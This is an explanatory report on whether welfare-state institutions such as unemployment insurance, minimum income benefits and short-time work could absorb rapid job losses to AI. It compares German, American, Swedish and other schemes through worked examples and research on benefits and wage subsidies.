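# Which Welfare State Institutions Could Absorb a Rapid Loss of Jobs to AI

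## What a welfare state does when wages stop

A welfare state is the set of public programmes that support people who cannot live on their own earnings, such as the old, the sick and people without work. Most working-age adults live on wages, so the programmes for people without work largely determine what happens to a household when one of its members loses a job. These programmes deal with people moving between jobs every year and with a recession every so often.

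Artificial intelligence (AI) could present welfare states with a less familiar problem, in which a large number of jobs disappear within months or a few years, many of them permanently. That has not happened so far. In July, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* that researchers had found little evidence of a sizable effect on the total number of jobs. If it did happen, people would depend on the income support their country already had and whatever it could set up quickly. According to Schaefer, European Union policymakers are assuming that their existing support will be enough.

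### One worker's first year

Germany is a convenient first example because its system has nearly all the usual parts. A hypothetical payroll clerk in Bremen is forty, has no children and has worked for the same firm for five years. At the end of January the firm, which now runs its payroll with an AI system, dismisses her.

German law obliges the firm to give her two months' notice, so her wages continue until the end of March. She may also get severance pay, a lump sum for the loss of the job. Germany has no general right to severance, but many employers pay it to settle or avoid a dispute. Notice and severance are about the fastest protection there is, because they come straight from the employer and require no claim to a public office. A freelancer doing the same payroll work would probably have neither.

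In April she moves to unemployment insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost a job, based on their earlier work or contributions and usually for a limited time. She qualifies because she has paid contributions for at least 12 of the last 30 months. She has to register as unemployed and apply for the benefit. The Federal Employment Agency then checks her claim and sends a written decision stating the amount and duration. If her papers are incomplete, the agency can pay her an advance on request, as long as her claim is valid in principle, according to Bremen's official guide, *Claim unemployment benefits*.

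The benefit is 60 percent of her former net pay (67 percent if she had a child), and at her age it lasts at most twelve months. A colleague of fifty-eight with four years of contributions could draw it for twenty-four months. The clerk's last payment covers the following March. Economists call using up the full period of unemployment insurance "benefit exhaustion."

A worker whose unemployment insurance runs out may still qualify for a minimum income benefit, which is tax-financed support for anyone whose household income falls below a set level, whatever their work record or previous salary. Someone who lives alone and has few savings will get enough to cover basic needs, but someone whose partner works full time may well get nothing. Dolls and Lay (2023), in *The Role of Income Support Systems as Income Stabilizers in Times of Crisis*, simulated a two-year unemployment shock across Europe.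 In the simulation, only about 30 percent of the Germans whose insurance ran out during the shock went on to receive the minimum income benefit, even though it is often called the last safety net.

Some people would go straight to the minimum income benefit because they have not paid into unemployment insurance. In Germany, workers in a "mini-job", a form of low-paid part-time employment, need not contribute, and the self-employed contribute only if they choose to, according to IamExpat's *Unemployment benefits in Germany (Arbeitslosengeld)*.

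Under short-time work, the state pays part of the wages for hours not worked, so the employment contract continues. The clerk's firm could have cut her hours this way instead of dismissing her, and she could have returned to full-time work if the firm ever needed her to.

### Measuring the support

The replacement rate is income while unemployed as a share of income while employed, and it depends on whose income is counted. The clerk keeps 60 percent of her own net pay, but if she has a partner who earns as much as she did, the couple keeps 80 percent of their joint income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes an indicator called *Benefits in unemployment, share of previous income*. It measures the share of disposable household income that remains after a set time out of work, including social assistance where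 the household qualifies for it. For a worker who had earned 67 percent of the average wage, the average across member countries was 62 percent after two months out of work in 2023. Well-paid professionals would generally keep a smaller share, since many countries cap the insurance benefit. The minimum income benefit for a single person without children averaged 36 percent of median disposable income.

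A high replacement rate helps only people who receive the benefit. Coverage is the share of people out of work who do. Researchers often estimate it by simulating the benefit rules, but some people who are entitled to a benefit never claim it. Dolls and Lay mention this as one reason why their simulated rates can differ from survey rates. The last measure needed to describe a single benefit is duration, the longest period for which it pays.

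For a whole country there is the income stabilisation coefficient, the share of a loss in market income that taxes and benefits offset. Market income is what people earn before the state takes or adds anything, and disposable income is what they have afterwards. Add up the losses of everyone the shock hits, and the coefficient is

τ = 1 − (total fall in disposable income ÷ total fall in market income)

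Dolls and Lay give the example of a fall of 100 euros in market income. With a coefficient of 0.4, disposable income falls by only 60 euros, and the state absorbs the other 40 through lower income tax, lower social insurance contributions or higher benefits. In the United Kingdom, most of the absorption comes from lower tax and contributions, which offset about 25 of every 100 pounds lost, according to EconPol's *British Welfare State Cushions About 36 Percent of Income Losses*. These reductions make the measured loss smaller, but a dismissed worker cannot pay rent with them, because the money that used to go in tax was never available to spend. The coefficient also doesn't measure how evenly support is distributed, so a country can have a high coefficient while a minority of its unemployed get no benefit at all.

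The clerk's insurance benefit and her lower tax bill are both automatic stabilisers, meaning tax or benefit rules that support incomes in a downturn without any new decision. Support that a government must first decide on, such as a one-off payment to every household or a six-month extension of unemployment insurance, is called discretionary. Eichhorst, Krause-Pilatus and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis Resilience of European Welfare States*, put the discretionary measures of EU member states in 2020 and 2021 at around 550 billion euros. They also found that countries with weaker automatic stabilisers tended to take stronger discretionary action (a correlation of about −0.5), much as earlier research had found for the financial crisis. So a country with weak automatic stabilisers may still help people a good deal, but only after its government decides to.

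### Types of welfare state

Countries combine these instruments in recognisable ways, and the best-known classification is by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen. His *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State* (1990) compares countries by decommodification, roughly the degree to which people can live decently without selling their labour. He gave little weight to whether a benefit merely existed, because a low, stigmatised payment leaves all but the most desperate looking for any job they can get, and an insurance benefit that depends entirely on contributions still rewards people for having worked.

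He found three clusters. The United States is a standard case of the liberal type, in which public benefits are modest, the state reserves much of its help for the poor, and everyone else buys extra protection privately. Germany belongs to the conservative type, in which social insurance dominates and preserves differences of status because benefits depend on a person's career. The state also expects the family to help first. Sweden is one of the clearest cases of the social democratic type, which puts all classes into one insurance system and makes benefits generous enough that the middle class has little reason to buy private insurance.

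Later researchers added two more types, and Eichhorst and colleagues use all five. The southern European type, such as Spain's, traditionally protected permanent employees with strict dismissal rules and left others, especially the young, with patchy support. The post-socialist type, such as Poland's, has low benefits both in unemployment insurance and in the support below it.

If the typology is right, a sudden loss of jobs should hurt different people in different countries. Liberal welfare states rely heavily on a minimum income benefit, so poor households get some support while a dismissed professional loses much of their income. In a conservative welfare state, the same professional does fairly well until the insurance runs out, while temporary workers, freelancers and recent graduates struggle. That divide should be even sharper in Southern Europe, and in post-socialist countries nearly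 everyone should lose a lot.

The social democratic type should do best, at least at first, because its insurance is both broad and generous. But it is expensive, and Esping-Andersen described it as "entirely dependent" on achieving full employment, because it needs as many people as possible paying in and as few as possible living on transfers. A recession interrupts full employment for a while, but permanent job losses on a large scale could end it.

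Simulations support part of this ranking. Eichhorst and colleagues and Dolls and Lay found that Nordic (social democratic) and continental (conservative) countries cushion incomes better than liberal and post-socialist countries do. Within southern Europe, long-lasting unemployment insurance gave Spain, Portugal and Italy stronger cushioning, whereas the minimum income benefit tended to matter more in Greece, Cyprus and Malta.

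That illustrates the main criticism of the typology, that real countries mix types. Esping-Andersen conceded this, noting that unemployment insurance in Sweden and Denmark was still essentially voluntary, which is not what one expects of a universal system. He also listed Denmark both among the countries close to the liberal type and among the candidates for the social democratic one. *Thirty years of the 'Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism'* (Powell, Yörük and Bargu) later compared 21 studies that classify rich democracies. Agreement was highest for Sweden, which 70 percent of the studies covering it called social democratic, and for Germany, which 68 percent called conservative. For the Netherlands, only 32 percent agreed on the most common label. Some of this disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things, so it does not prove that the types are imaginary, but it does make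 the typology a poor basis for predicting what a Dutch worker would receive.

Countries also change their welfare systems. Eichhorst and colleagues describe how Denmark cut benefits and tightened work requirements after the financial crisis, how Spain introduced a national minimum income benefit in 2020, and how Ireland, which long paid flat-rate benefits, recently moved to benefits linked to earnings. A country's type of welfare state therefore offers a reasonable first guess about who would be left out, but checking that guess requires reading the current rules.

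### The delay before money arrives

None of this helps with next month's rent unless the money comes in time. The usual way of dividing the delay goes back to the American economist Milton Friedman, who in 1948, in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, separated the time between a need for action and its recognition, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects. Friedman wanted to steady the economy as a whole, so the effects he had in mind were changes in spending and employment. For a household the effect that counts is money in the bank. The recognition lag is therefore the time a government takes to notice a shock, the decision lag the time it takes to authorise a response, and the delivery lag the time it takes to get money to people. (Friedman put the processing of claims in his middle stage. From the claimant's side it belongs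 to delivery.)

Automatic stabilisers avoid the recognition lag and the decision lag. A payroll clerk in Bremen who loses her job can receive benefits before anyone in Berlin notices that payroll clerks are losing their jobs. She still has to wait for the agency to process her claim. Friedman thought good administration could make this delay negligible, but that is less plausible when claims multiply than in an ordinary month.

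All three lags delay discretionary support, and recognition could take unusually long for job losses to AI because unemployment statistics rarely show whether people lost their jobs to software. Governments can shorten the decision lag by deciding in advance. They can legislate an automatic trigger, which expands support once a published statistic crosses a threshold, or delegated power, which lets ministers or agencies change benefits without a new act of parliament. Neither does much to shorten the delivery lag. Writing about taxes, Friedman pointed out that even when a government has settled every change beforehand, officials still have to inform everyone involved, adapt their procedures and send out new forms.

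Friedman described automatic transfers as a shock absorber that eases the fall in incomes while other forces bring employment back. Structural job loss means the loss of jobs that do not return when the economy recovers. After such a loss, the clerk's benefit would begin as promptly as in a recession, but it would still stop after twelve months, whether or not anyone was hiring payroll clerks.

### How to judge a scheme

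The clerk's year provides four tests for any scheme that might have to deal with a rapid loss of jobs: whom it reaches, how much of the lost income it replaces, how soon it pays, and how long it lasts. German unemployment insurance serves her fairly well on the first three, but it runs out. The minimum income benefit has no time limit, but it pays less and may exclude her because of her partner's salary. A country can combine schemes so that one makes up for another's weaknesses, provided that people actually move from one to the next.

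People disagree about which institutions to rely on. Some would use unemployment insurance, which already exists in most rich countries and pays benefits linked to earlier earnings. Others would pay employers to keep their workers, so that fewer people need benefits. A third group wants cash support that does not depend on a work record because, in their view, insurance misses too many people and stops too soon. Others propose a separate insurance against job loss from AI, with its own rules and funding. Some also argue that any welfare state financed from wages would run short of money just when many people stopped earning them.

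## The case for relying on unemployment insurance

The main argument for relying on unemployment insurance is that it can pay claims even though nobody knows which jobs AI would eliminate first. A payroll clerk and a translator who lose their jobs in the same week file the same kind of claim at the same office. The insurance is also an automatic stabiliser, so its payments would rise automatically if a million more people filed claims.

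The argument has organised support in the United States. Evermore (2026) made it in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, recommends higher benefits, longer duration and wider eligibility to prepare for whatever AI does. The economist Martha Gimbel makes the case most bluntly in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument.

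Gimbel's main reason is that forecasts about particular jobs have a poor record. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, and radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had acted on his forecast by subsidizing radiologists would have spent the money on the wrong people. Data on job losses that have already happened are not much clearer. Researchers found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but Gimbel points out that the decline began immediately after ChatGPT came out, before companies could have worked out how to use it. If economists can't agree on why a whole group lost work, a claims officer is unlikely to be able to determine why one person did.

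The pandemic gave an example of what happens when officials have to verify why people are out of work. In 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary insurance left out, and claimants had to be out of work because of COVID-19. Several states asked for the reason only on the first claim. That autumn, Evermore recounts, the Department of Labor told these states that they needed a reason for every week, so they had to go back to everyone they had paid. Those who did not answer counted as overpaid, even if they had never received the question. A benefit that required proof of displacement by AI could easily create the same problems, since it is harder to verify that software replaced a worker than that a lockdown took place.

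Eligibility for ordinary unemployment insurance depends partly on the worker's conduct, which an employer can confirm or dispute, but not on why the employer no longer needed the worker. States usually disqualify people who quit without good cause, lost the job through misconduct or turned down suitable work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation*.

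None of these advocates thinks the American system is ready. Evermore calls it "threadbare" and says nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020, when weekly claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million. She argues that Congress had left the system unrepaired for decades and so had to add new programmes on top of it during an emergency. Those programmes still paid 53 million people about $850 billion. Bipartisan commissions had recommended repairs in 1980 and 1996.

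### One office worker in two countries

The problems a repaired system would have to fix are easier to see in a single unemployment claim, such as that of a 45-year-old office administrator who earns $5,000 a month, has worked steadily for years and loses her job in 2026.

In the United States, a worker who loses her job applies to her state for unemployment insurance. The country has 53 programmes, covering the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Employers pay for them through federal and state payroll taxes. Federal law sets broad requirements and each state decides the rest, including how much it pays and for how long.

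Her state first checks whether she earned enough during a "base period", typically four calendar quarters before the claim. Alabama requires total earnings of at least one and a half times her best quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). She earned $15,000 in each quarter, so she qualifies easily.

Alabama then calculates her weekly benefit by dividing her average earnings in her two best quarters by 26. That comes to $577, half her weekly pay, but the state pays nobody more than $275 a week. She therefore gets about $1,190 a month, or 24 percent of her former salary before tax. Alabama also limits the total to 14 times the weekly benefit, so her payments stop after $3,850.

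Iowa recalculates its maximum benefit each year from the wages of its insured workers, and the limit varies with the number of dependents. The top rate rose to $790 a week in July, according to Iowa Workforce Development (2026). At that rate she could get about $3,420 a month, nearly three times what Alabama would pay her for losing the same job.

Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* listed maximums from 12 weeks in Florida and North Carolina to 30 in Massachusetts. A permanent programme, Extended Benefits, can add 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high, with the federal government and the state each paying half. No state met the conditions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the 2026 edition.

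Now suppose she does the same work in Sweden. At a simplified exchange rate of ten kronor to the dollar, her salary is 50,000 kronor a month. Sweden provides unemployment insurance through unemployment funds, most of which grew out of trade unions. Joining one is voluntary and costs a monthly fee, but the state writes the benefit rules and pays most of the cost. Someone who never joined can still get a smaller benefit.

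Since October 2025, eligibility in Sweden has depended on past income instead of hours worked. She must have earned at least 120,000 kronor over twelve months, with at least 11,000 kronor in four of those months. She registers with the Public Employment Service and applies to her unemployment fund. Because she has been a member for more than a year, she gets 80 percent of her previous income, but only on the first 34,000 kronor a month. Her monthly benefit is therefore 27,200 kronor, or $2,720, which is 54 percent of her salary. The rate falls to 70 percent after 100 benefit days and to 65 percent after 200. With a steady work record, she can draw benefits for 300 days, which last almost fourteen months because the fund counts five days a week.

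Sweden's cap also limits benefits, and an Iowan with enough dependents may initially receive more than a Swede, though many Swedish white-collar unions offer their members extra insurance for income above the cap. The systems differ more in how long benefits last. Over her whole claim, the same worker could collect more than $30,000 in Sweden but $3,850 in Alabama. Whether unemployment insurance can handle job losses from AI therefore depends on the system.

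### What the money does

The best evidence on how benefits help households comes from bank account data. In Ganong and Noel's *Consumer spending during unemployment*, a study of nearly 200,000 accounts in more ordinary times, spending on nondurable goods fell by 6 percent when people lost their jobs, stayed largely stable while they received insurance, and fell by another 13 percent when the benefits ran out. People could foresee when their benefits would end but didn't save enough to avoid the second drop.

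Ganong and Noel (2019) calculated that paying unemployment benefits for longer steadies consumption four times as much as paying higher benefits. That matters a great deal after a structural job loss, when more people would exhaust their benefits.

During the pandemic, Congress made the largest increase in unemployment benefits in American history. It added $600 a week to every claim from April to July 2020, let the supplement lapse, and brought it back at $300 in January 2021. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) tracks the effects week by week in the accounts of JPMorgan Chase customers, covering about 1.5 million spells of unemployment in 44 states.

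The researchers used delays in paying benefits to separate the effect of the money from the effect of losing a job. State offices had more claims than they could process, so among people who all stopped receiving pay at the end of March 2020, some got their first benefit in April and others not until June. The two groups had previously spent similar amounts, and the researchers compared how their spending changed between March and May. For each extra dollar of benefits, people spent 42 cents within a month.

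That figure covers regular benefits and the supplement together, and comes from the most unusual weeks of the pandemic. To isolate the effect of the supplements, the researchers compared unemployed households with employed ones that had similar incomes and had received stimulus cheques at the same time. Spending fell by 31 cents for each dollar lost when the $600 supplement ended, and rose by 28 cents for each dollar gained when the $300 supplement began. Households with little in the bank in 2018 responded about twice as strongly as the others.

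This is good evidence that unemployment insurance protects more people than the claimant. The money a dismissed administrator spends on groceries and haircuts helps keep other people employed, and Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements explain more than 20 percent of the recovery in total spending. But the $600 supplement was unusually large. Most recipients got more from unemployment benefits than they had from their jobs, and they spent more than they had before the pandemic. No serious proposal for AI would repeat that. When the supplement was $300, the typical recipient's benefits roughly matched their old pay, and recipients spent about as much as comparable people who still had jobs.

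### Whether benefits slow the search for work

The traditional worry about generous insurance is that people take longer to find jobs. Ganong and colleagues tested it in two ways.

The simpler test compares the share of recipients starting a new job each week just before and just after the supplements changed. The rate rose by 0.76 percentage points when the $600 supplement ended and fell by 0.59 points when the $300 one began. Both changes were larger than the change at any of 30 other dates when policy stayed the same.

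The second test compares workers with different past earnings, since everyone got the same dollar supplement. Suppose regular insurance replaces half of each worker's pay. An extra $600 a week then brings a worker who earned $600 a week to 150 percent of their old pay, and one who earned $1,200 to 100 percent. If benefits discourage work, lower earners should respond more, and they did. The implied effects are about twice as large as in the first test, at roughly 1.4 points for the $600 supplement and 1.2 for the $300 one.

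All of these effects are small compared with the fall of four percentage points in the weekly rate at the start of the pandemic. That fall began a month before the first supplement. A 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by between 0.6 and 2.2 percent, less than earlier studies had typically found. Ganong and colleagues attribute only about 5 percent of the pandemic's employment shortfall to the supplements.

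These findings would only partly carry over to job losses from AI. The study attributes about half of its difference from earlier research to the supplements being temporary and arriving when few people were finding jobs anyway. That half should apply in any deep slump. The rest came from features of the pandemic, including the many employers who recalled their old staff when they reopened. A firm that has automated its payroll department won't recall those workers. The study therefore supports large temporary increases in benefits during a collapse in hiring. It is weaker evidence for permanently higher benefits when plenty of jobs are open, where the older, larger estimates are probably a better guide.

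Ending benefits may also do more to push people back to work than reducing them. The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* cites a pandemic study by Coombs and colleagues in which losing the underlying benefit made people more likely to return to work, while losing the $300 supplement did not. Insurance with no time limit could therefore make some people slower to return to work, at least while there are jobs to return to.

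### Insurance and industrial robots

A pandemic is an imperfect stand-in for automation. An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo, 2024), comes closest to a direct test. Brollo examined whether American local labour markets with more generous unemployment insurance fared better between 2000 and 2007, when manufacturers were installing industrial robots. Brollo measured generosity by the maximum benefit amount and duration that state law allowed.

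Local wages and robot purchases can affect each other, and a declining industry might automate because it is declining. Brollo therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

Robots reduced both employment and wages. Wages fell about two thirds less in the states with more generous insurance, and the difference was clearest for workers without a college degree. Brollo attributes this to better benefits, which let people hold out for a job that suited their skills instead of taking the first one available. Employment fell by about as much in both groups of states, so more generous insurance didn't save jobs, but it doesn't seem to have kept people out of work either.

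That is encouraging, but states that pay generous benefits differ in many other ways, such as the strength of their unions, which may account for some of the protection. Employers also adopted robots over years and mostly in factories, so a displaced machinist could look for work in another part of the economy, whereas an administrator displaced by AI might find that other office jobs were disappearing too.

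### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

The most developed plan for repairing the American system is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released in draft on October 23, 2026. It would add national minimum standards to the federal tax code's requirements that state unemployment laws must meet for employers to keep a large credit against their federal unemployment tax. No state has ever wanted to lose that credit, so states would have a strong reason to comply.

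Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Weekly benefits would be at least 75 percent of the worker's average weekly earnings in their best quarter, up to a state cap no lower than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would also have to count recent earnings that some now ignore, and stop turning people away just because they want part-time work of 20 hours or more.

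The administrator earns $5,000 a month, and 75 percent of that is $865 a week. If the average wage in her state were $1,200 a week, the lowest permitted cap would limit her benefit to $800. She would receive about $3,470 a month, or 69 percent of her old salary, and $20,800 over 26 weeks. Under Alabama's current rules, she would receive less than a fifth of that total.

The bill would also have the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits and make them last longer. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could run for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The bill would provide a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the insurance system, including gig workers, and a programme called Transition Wages to support displaced workers while they retrain. Wyden has drafted a separate tax on data centres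 to raise money for worker assistance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

The bill's chances of passing soon look poor. All four sponsors are Democrats, and Blake expected it to struggle in a committee that Republicans control. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to introduce the bill again. An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), went to the same committee in July 2025 and had not become law fifteen months later, when Wyden presented an expanded draft.

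The parties do agree on fighting fraud and improving administration. In 2024 Wyden and Mike Crapo, the committee's leading Republican, sponsored a bill on both, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024). The House has passed two unemployment bills in this Congress to deal with improper pandemic payments, and both would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to pursue fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Better administration would get money out faster, but it would not raise Alabama's maximum benefit of $275 a week.

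Even if the bill passed tomorrow, states could wait until January 2028 to apply the new minimums, so someone who lost a job to AI next summer might not benefit.

### Built for short spells

Some economists who take AI displacement seriously think that relying on unemployment insurance addresses the wrong problem. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, Monroe (2026) argued that sweeping job losses would require responses other than unemployment insurance.

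Unemployment insurance suits a short gap between similar jobs. Benefits last about half a year in most states, which is long enough for a laid-off administrator if other firms are hiring for the same role. The amount is based on the worker's old salary, which works for someone whose next job will pay about the same. Claimants must also keep applying for work, which makes sense only if suitable jobs exist. In November the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed that every claimant complete at least five search activities a week. Under that rule, someone whose occupation is disappearing could end up applying for many jobs that will soon be gone.

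Supporters can fairly reply that legislatures choose how long benefits last. Sweden pays for almost fourteen months and Denmark for up to two years. Since recipients' spending holds up while benefits last, longer benefits would do much to protect people who take longer to find work. The bank account evidence suggests that reformers who can afford only one improvement should usually choose more weeks over more money per week, although in a state that pays $275 a week they could reasonably want both.

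Evermore has a partial answer for workers who need to change occupations, which is to rebuild the Employment Service, a public job-placement agency that Congress set up in 1933 and then let decline. Its staff would meet a laid-off administrator, for example, soon after she lost her job, work out which of her skills other employers wanted, and help her avoid fake vacancies. Evermore thinks most people need this more than lengthy retraining. The proposal sounds sensible, and cheap compared with the benefits themselves, but it works only if other employers want those skills.

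The argument for insurance starts to fail if there are no jobs to return to. A reader who commented on Gimbel's article reasoned that if AI can do every job, a benefit that stops after six months is useless, so the time limit would have to be removed. The search requirement would have to go too, because nobody could satisfy it. People would then receive support for life depending on how their last job ended, while a student who never had one would get nothing. Removing the work-history condition as well would result in a universal basic income.

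The reasoning is sound, but it depends on nearly all jobs disappearing. If AI removed a tenth of jobs in two years and employers were still hiring for many of the rest, most displaced workers would need a decent income for a year or two and some help changing occupation. Sweden's unemployment insurance comes fairly close to providing that income, but Alabama's does not.

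## The case for paying employers to keep workers

Supporters of wage subsidies would pay employers part of the wage bill so that they dismiss fewer people, whereas unemployment insurance pays workers after they lose their jobs. Workers are still paid through the usual payroll, and one firm's application can cover several hundred people who would otherwise all file unemployment claims in the same week.

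Much of the enthusiasm comes from Germany, where unemployment barely rose in 2009 although the economy shrank by more than 5 percent. Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026) oppose the latest extension of German short-time work in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, but still call short-time work the most important instrument for stabilising employment in a crisis. They work at the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, which runs the scheme.

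### Half a job in Bremen

Suppose the payroll clerk's firm in Bremen loses half its orders and wants to halve her hours instead of dismissing her. If the firm has a works council, which staff elect to represent them, the firm and the council must agree to the cut in writing. The firm then notifies the local employment agency, explaining why work has fallen and why it expects it to recover. At least a third of the staff in the firm or department must lose more than 10 percent of their gross pay that month, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's leaflet for employers, *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026). The firm must also have tried to avoid the cut, for instance by having people use up leftover holiday.

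The clerk's employer calculates her benefit, pays it to her and claims it back from the agency every month, so she doesn't have to apply. The agency pays provisionally and checks the wage records after the short-time work has ended. This gets money out quickly, but the agency finds some mistakes and fraud only later.

The benefit replaces 60 percent of the net pay she loses, the same rate as in unemployment insurance. If she normally takes home €2,400 a month, she would take home about €1,400 on half her gross wage, which is more than half because income tax takes a smaller share of a lower wage. The benefit replaces €600 of the €1,000 she loses, so she ends up with €2,000, or 83 percent of her usual pay. If the firm dismissed her, unemployment insurance would pay her €1,440. Short-time work doesn't use up that insurance, so if the firm lets her go a year later, she can still draw it in full.

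The firm bears some of the cost. It splits social contributions with her for the hours she works, but for the lost hours it pays the full health, long-term care and pension contributions itself, calculated on 80 percent of the lost gross wage. If she normally earns €3,600 gross and loses half her hours, the firm owes contributions on €1,440. At a combined rate of roughly 40 percent, that is about €570 a month for hours she doesn't work, which gives the firm a reason not to keep people it will never need again. In 2009 and 2020 the government took over more of these costs to encourage firms to use the scheme.

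A firm can normally use short-time work for twelve months. The government can extend this to 24 by ordinance when conditions across the labour market are exceptional. The *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) does so, but only until 31 December 2026.

### Furlough and work sharing

Britain had no such scheme when the pandemic began, so it improvised one. The state paid 80 percent of a furloughed employee's usual wages, up to £2,500 a month. For the first few months, furloughed employees could not do any work for the firm, so an employer that needed someone two days a week had to either pay their full wage or go without their work. The government allowed part-time furlough from July 2020.

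Denmark's temporary scheme was more generous to workers but required more of both them and their employers. The state paid 75 percent of a salaried employee's wage up to a cap, and the employer topped it up to full pay. Employees gave up a few days of holiday, and participating firms could not dismiss anyone for economic reasons. Both countries set up their schemes as emergency measures and later closed them, whereas a German firm can apply for short-time work in any year.

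The United States has a little-known permanent version called short-time compensation, or work sharing, which a little over half the states offer as part of unemployment insurance. A worker whose employer cuts their hours by half gets half the weekly benefit they would receive if fully unemployed. The office administrator on $5,000 a month, whose full benefit in Iowa would be $790 a week, would keep about $577 a week in wages and receive $395 in benefits. Together, these equal 84 percent of her old pay before tax, very close to what the clerk gets in Bremen.

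The American work-sharing formula can be adequate, at least in a state with decent benefits, but few employers use it. Even in 2020, work sharing accounted for only one or two percent of Americans drawing unemployment benefits. Employers have to submit a plan to the state, the claims can raise their unemployment taxes later, and layoffs are easy and familiar. A government that wanted to rely on work sharing during a wave of job losses to AI would first have to persuade many employers to try it.

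### Whether the subsidies save jobs

Firms that apply for short-time work are usually in trouble, so comparing them with other firms would make the scheme appear to destroy jobs. Giupponi and Landais avoid this problem in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, which uses Italian social security records from the financial crisis. Italian firms could use the main scheme only if they belonged to certain industries and had more than 15 employees. They could therefore compare firms on either side of the size limit, and check whether the same gap appeared in industries that the scheme didn't cover.

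Landais and Giupponi found that access to the scheme greatly reduced the hours people worked and greatly increased the number of people firms kept on. Firms were cutting hours instead of staff, as supporters would hope. But in the 2018 version of their paper, they estimated that the overall gain in welfare was small. Firms with low productivity were especially likely to join, which made the scheme less valuable to workers in the long run. When the slump persisted, the scheme also kept people from moving to better employers.

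More firms use short-time work in a recession either because their orders fall and the existing rules cover them, or because the government has loosened the rules. *Does short-time work save jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) separates the two for Germany in 2009 and finds that use under the existing rules saved jobs at a reasonable cost, while loosening the rules had no effect. If that holds generally, a country gains most from having a scheme in place before the shock, and rather little from making it more generous halfway through.

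A sudden rule change in 2012 allowed a cleaner test. In December, worried about the euro crisis, the government raised the limit on short-time work from six months to twelve with almost no warning. Firms that had started by May had already used up their six months, while firms that had started in June could continue for up to twelve. Fitzenberger and colleagues report a study by Brinkmann and others that followed the workers in both groups for up to four years and found that the extra six months made no difference to whether they had jobs. Wages grew about five percentage points faster at the firms with the longer subsidy, so much of the money seems to have gone into pay at firms that didn't need help to keep their staff. However, the feared recession never came, and a longer limit might do more in one.

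British evidence is harder to interpret because nearly every employer could furlough staff at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. But more than a million people were still on furlough when the scheme closed in September 2021, and unemployment kept falling afterwards, so most of them evidently returned to their jobs or found new ones quickly. Employers were badly short of staff that autumn, though, which may not be true after a wave of automation.

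Together, these studies make a good case for short-time work when the lost work is going to return, but a much weaker one when it isn't.

### When the work is not coming back

German law already makes this distinction. Automation can count as an economic reason for short-time work if wider economic developments are behind it, but the loss of work must be temporary. The agency must be able to expect, with some probability, that the firm will return to full hours in the foreseeable future. If the clerk's firm has permanently moved its payroll work to an AI system, it can't honestly claim that those hours will return. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude jobs that AI had eliminated.

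The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a firm with falling orders may also be automating. German industry has faced a similar mix of weak demand and lasting competition from China for several years. The trade union federation DGB welcomed the extension to 24 months and called short-time work a proven bridge. The employers' federation BDA (2025) was much less supportive, even though its members receive the subsidy. It argued that short-time work suits temporary downturns and only prolongs the standstill when the problem is structural. Employers also help pay for the scheme through their contributions, and the agency expects to need up to €9 billion in federal loans this year, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *BA-Haushalt 2027* (2026).

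The evidence partly supports the employers' side. Between 2009 and 2018, about 6 percent of the German firms on short-time work used it for as long as the law allowed. The other firms made up their staff losses within a year. The firms that used the full period kept shrinking after the subsidy ended, mostly because people left for other employers, and their workers were no more likely to become unemployed. Fitzenberger and colleagues conclude that long subsidies delay moves to other jobs. That delay is a real drawback if other employers want those workers, but after a large AI shock they might not.

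To reduce the problem, Giupponi told Bocconi University, firms should pay part of the cost, so that the ones that apply are those with a future. The German researchers would raise the firm's share the longer it stays in the scheme, and would consider requiring training after about six months. During the pandemic, Spain rewarded people for moving to another employer, but nobody has good evidence yet on whether this worked.

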